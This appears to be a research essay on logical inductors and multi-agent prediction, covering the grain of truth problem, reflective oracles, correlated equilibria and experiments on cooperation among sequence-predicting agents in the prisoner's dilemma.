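A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009) explains that events can be predictable even when price changes are not. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 10/11, so a share in heads should cost about 91 cents. Another head would raise the price for the following flip to about 92 cents, and a tail would lower it to about 83. The average of these two prices, weighted by their probabilities, is today's price of 91 cents. A trader that knows exactly how the others will react to each result therefore gains nothing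 from that knowledge unless it also knows something about the coin that the price doesn't reflect.

Predicting other traders matters more when profits come from resale. Another commenter gives the example of the Dutch tulip craze, in which a bulb was worth buying only if someone else would later pay more for it. A sentence that nobody will prove or refute is a little like a tulip bulb, because one of the main ways to profit from it is to buy low and sell high. But prices in a logical inductor converge, so no efficient trader can make unlimited profits this way.

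Some traders can also make themselves hard to predict. Richard Ngo's example is a trader that does the opposite of what the market expects once the market becomes too confident. Suppose this trader buys shares in some proposition when the price of "this trader will buy today" is below 80 cents, and sells when it is above 80. As with other sentences about their own price, the price should approach 80 cents, and the trader should buy about 80% of the time. The market can learn how often the trader buys, but not what it will do on a given day.

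This limit is less serious than it seems, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. If the trader uses the same rule every day, its orders shrink towards zero as the price approaches 80 cents. The trades that the market can't predict are therefore very small.

### Letting traders see each other's orders

According to Ngo, Scott Garrabrant has suggested that traders could see each other's trades just before they happen and base their own orders on them. The market would then have to find a fixed point, a set of orders that are all consistent with one another. For example, suppose one trader orders 2 shares plus half of whatever a second trader orders, while the second orders 6 shares minus half of whatever the first orders. Their orders are consistent only if each orders 4 shares.

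If orders vary continuously and budgets limit their size, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one consistent set of orders exists, but there may be many. If two traders copy each other, they could both buy ten shares or both sell ten, and something has to determine which. The same problem arises with the motor that makes several predictions come true.

Ngo expects such a market to differ meaningfully from a logical inductor. One difference is that visible orders let traders see who is buying, not just the price. A trader that knew nothing about medicine could follow whichever trader had the best record on medical questions, without simulating that trader's program. This would be profitable only if the specialist lacked the money to move the price all the way to its own forecast.

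### The grain of truth problem

Agents outside the market are harder to represent, because they may be as complex as the market itself. Game theorists have studied this problem for learners that use Bayes' rule. Such a learner can never believe a hypothesis that it gave zero probability at the start. To be sure of learning what an opponent will do, it must give the opponent's actual strategy positive probability, a condition called a "grain of truth".

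In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each responding optimally to their beliefs about the others. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

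Large sets of strategies that meet this condition are hard to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two opponents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

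Simulating the opponent doesn't solve this. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that simulation fails when two programs each try to predict the other's output, because if each runs the other, neither finishes.

Leike and colleagues instead let the programs consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions even about programs that use it.

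1. List every program that can consult the oracle. Each program describes a possible environment, including any opponents in it. If a program sometimes runs forever without answering, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one answer or another.
2. Give each program a weight and combine their forecasts. A program with access to the oracle can compute the combined forecast, so this forecast is also on the list.
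3. Find the best response to the combined forecast. To compare two actions, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with a probability of ½ plus half the difference between the actions' values. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 50%. If one action is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5, the probability is 60%, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the better action.
4. Let the oracle break ties. If the two actions have exactly the same value, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is a best response.

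The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle. Each agent can consider every opponent of this kind, including those that reason just as it does.

The random answers are needed for games such as matching pennies, in which two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable player, so both have to randomise. A rational player will do this only if both sides are worth exactly the same to it. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that a tiny random change in the payoffs would almost certainly break this tie, and that rational players would then fail to learn to predict each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* replies that its games don't allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can influence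 the exact values enough to keep them equal. It also gives a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and says that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove this case entirely correctly.

A grain of truth may not be enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the time. The other always plays heads and wins one-third of the time. Each believes that if it changed strategy it would very probably never win again, so neither does. Leike and colleagues solve this version of the problem of untaken actions with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The players then explore enough to get close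 to an equilibrium.

The most doubtful assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes this as hard to justify in general, but suggests it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. Traders in a market are parts of one mind in this sense, and they already share something similar to an oracle, because they all see the same prices and can respond to them.

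These results show that agents can have consistent beliefs about equally powerful agents. But each agent in the theorems already tries to maximise a reward, so the results don't establish that prediction alone leads to such beliefs.

### Logical inductors playing games

A logical inductor only has to avoid leaving patterns that an efficient trader could exploit, so it doesn't need a trader that matches its opponent exactly. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers agents that are built on inductors and play the same game repeatedly. Each agent usually makes the move its inductor predicts will do best, and occasionally explores.

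If the inductors are about equally strong, their long-run behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light produces one at a crossroads, because no driver gains by ignoring the light while the others obey it. The proof relies on the inductors' forecasts being right on average. Suppose an agent playing chicken swerves only on days when it gives the other driver at least a 60% chance of going straight, and swerving is the best response to any such forecast. Over those days, the other driver goes straight at least about 60% of the time, so swerving is also the best response to how the other driver behaved.

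The post illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. Suppose a rich trader in the first driver's inductor makes swerving look bad on even days, and one in the second driver's inductor does the same on odd days. Each inductor learns when the other driver goes straight, and its own driver swerves on those days. The pattern probably continues after the rich traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on the wrong day crashes. The post calls this plausible but doesn't prove it.

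The drivers coordinate well, but neither inductor needs to represent the other as an agent. Each only has to learn which days are dangerous, as it might learn a train timetable. Reaching an equilibrium is therefore only weak evidence that a market models the agents it plays against.

The proof also assumes that, in the long run, an agent can learn nothing about its opponent's move from its own. This assumption fails if one inductor is much stronger than the other. Suppose a weak inductor plays matching pennies and wins $1 when the coins differ and 10 cents when both show heads. Its opponent can predict the weak inductor's preferred move, but not its random explorations. If both randomised as in the Nash equilibrium, the weak inductor would average about 53 cents a round. Instead it plays heads almost every time and gets 10 cents, because it can fool its opponent only when it explores.

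A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in a non-trivial case, such as between perfectly symmetric players. Identical players seem more likely to violate it, because if two agents run the same program on the same information, each agent's move is very good evidence of the other's.

### When other agents model the market

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that agents that deal with others tend to develop models of themselves. Its example is a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees the opponent miss it. The player decides to leave the piece there for another turn, and moves quickly to avoid hinting that there is anything to think about. This requires some idea of how the player's behaviour looks to the opponent. The opponent might allow for such tricks, the player might allow for that, and so on. Since no one can work through an endless hierarchy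 of beliefs, the argument is that agents in this position benefit from a stable model of themselves.

The post also cites the theory that human intelligence developed largely to deal with complex social lives. It acknowledges that social pressure alone can't explain human intelligence, because some primates live in large groups without having become comparably intelligent.

A market that acts through its own prices has to predict itself, and the introspection theorems show that a logical inductor can learn to do so. It is harder to say whether the market would also represent how other agents predict it.

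Suppose another robot gives way whenever it expects ours to go straight. One trader might model the other robot's reasoning about ours. Another might forecast that the other robot gives way whenever our market's price for "go straight" is above 50 cents. If their forecasts are equally accurate, both traders do equally well. The first trader would gain an advantage only if this pattern stopped holding, for example because a wall blocked the other robot's view.

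*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some modelling of this kind by default. The paper's ideal agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, and it gives simpler universes more probability. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, but two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000. The agent therefore starts with some expectation that other agents resemble it, and treats its own actions as evidence about theirs.

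This can change what the agent does. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting always scores 1 more, whatever the other player does. But suppose the agent believes that, whichever move it makes, there is an 80% chance that the other player will make the same one. It then expects 0.6 from cooperating (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1) and 0.4 from defecting (0.2 × 2), so it cooperates, as it would for any chance above 75%. People disagree about whether such evidence is a good reason to cooperate, just as they do about Newcomb's problem.

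Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each acts nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs, if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. They use reflective oracles to meet that condition. But a logical inductor can list its traders in any order, so it need not favour hypotheses in which other agents resemble it. Their ideal agent also chooses actions to gain reward, and no computer could run it exactly.

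### An experiment with sequence predictors

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a practical version of this idea. They trained small neural networks to predict the moves, observations and rewards in 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

To choose a move, the agent starts with the network's prediction of the agent's next move, then shifts it towards the move that earns more in simulated continuations of the game, each 15 rounds long. If one move earns 10 points more than the other in these simulations, its odds rise by about 10%. Weis and colleagues then retrain the network on the resulting games, so it learns to predict the shifted behaviour. This resembles Demski's idea of an actuator that nudges a predictor's beliefs about itself towards success. The agent as a whole responds to reward,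 even though the network learns only to predict.

The network first learned from 200,000 games between simple players with random strategies. It then trained for 30 phases of 20,000 games each. The agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent. Each simple opponent had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it faced.

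Over ten runs, the learning agents converged on cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes to the training separately. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each game whether it faced a learning agent or a simple opponent, and gave it the simple opponent's probabilities. In the other, they trained the agent only against another learning agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

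Further experiments suggest how cooperation arose. An agent trained only against simple opponents learned to identify each opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. When Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to exploit the first agent's adaptation and took more than its share of the reward. They then trained two such exploiters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperating. This last step was less reliable with a standard reinforcement-learning method, since some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

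The simple opponents show how rewarding accuracy alone can favour learning about another player. Suppose an opponent has cooperated after nine of the last ten rounds in which both players cooperated. If every rate of cooperation was equally likely at the start, the chance that it will cooperate after the next such round is 10/12, or about 83%. A predictor that ignored the record would assign 50%, so a trader that kept count would take money from one that didn't. But keeping five running counts is a very limited way to model an agent, and it would work just as well for predicting five biased coins.

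The two versions that ended in defection show that cooperation depended on having varied opponents that the agent had to identify for itself. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents modelled each other, because Weis and colleagues measured how the agents played, not what the networks represented. Still, the results count against the idea that any good predictor will develop rich models of other agents whatever it learns from, since an agent whose opponent always defects can predict it perfectly by expecting defection.

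### Separating ability, reward and default

Similar games could show how far each claim holds for a market. An experimenter could have traders bet on the moves of opponents that pursue their own payoffs, and pay the traders only for accuracy. One trader, written by hand, would forecast each move by working out which move would serve the opponent best. If its forecasts were accurate, the market could represent such opponents. If the trader started with 1% of the money and its share grew at the expense of traders that only counted past moves, the market would also reward this kind of modelling. To find out whether modelling arises by default, the experimenter would remove the hand-written trader and fill the market with randomly generated programs, in a different order for each run.

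The experimenter would also need a way to recognise a trader that models its opponents, such as changing the opponents' payoffs halfway through a game and announcing the change to everyone. A trader that considers what the opponents want should revise its forecasts immediately, while a trader that only counts moves has to wait for new moves.

Testing whether being modelled leads to self-modelling requires a different comparison. In some runs, opponents would see the market's prices for its own next move before choosing theirs, and in others they would see prices copied from an unrelated market. If traders that work out how opponents will interpret the market's prices grew rich only when opponents could see those prices, that would be good evidence that being modelled makes self-modelling profitable. To rule out the possibility that these traders use a simple rule linking prices to moves,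 experimenters would also have to change how opponents interpret the prices and announce the change.
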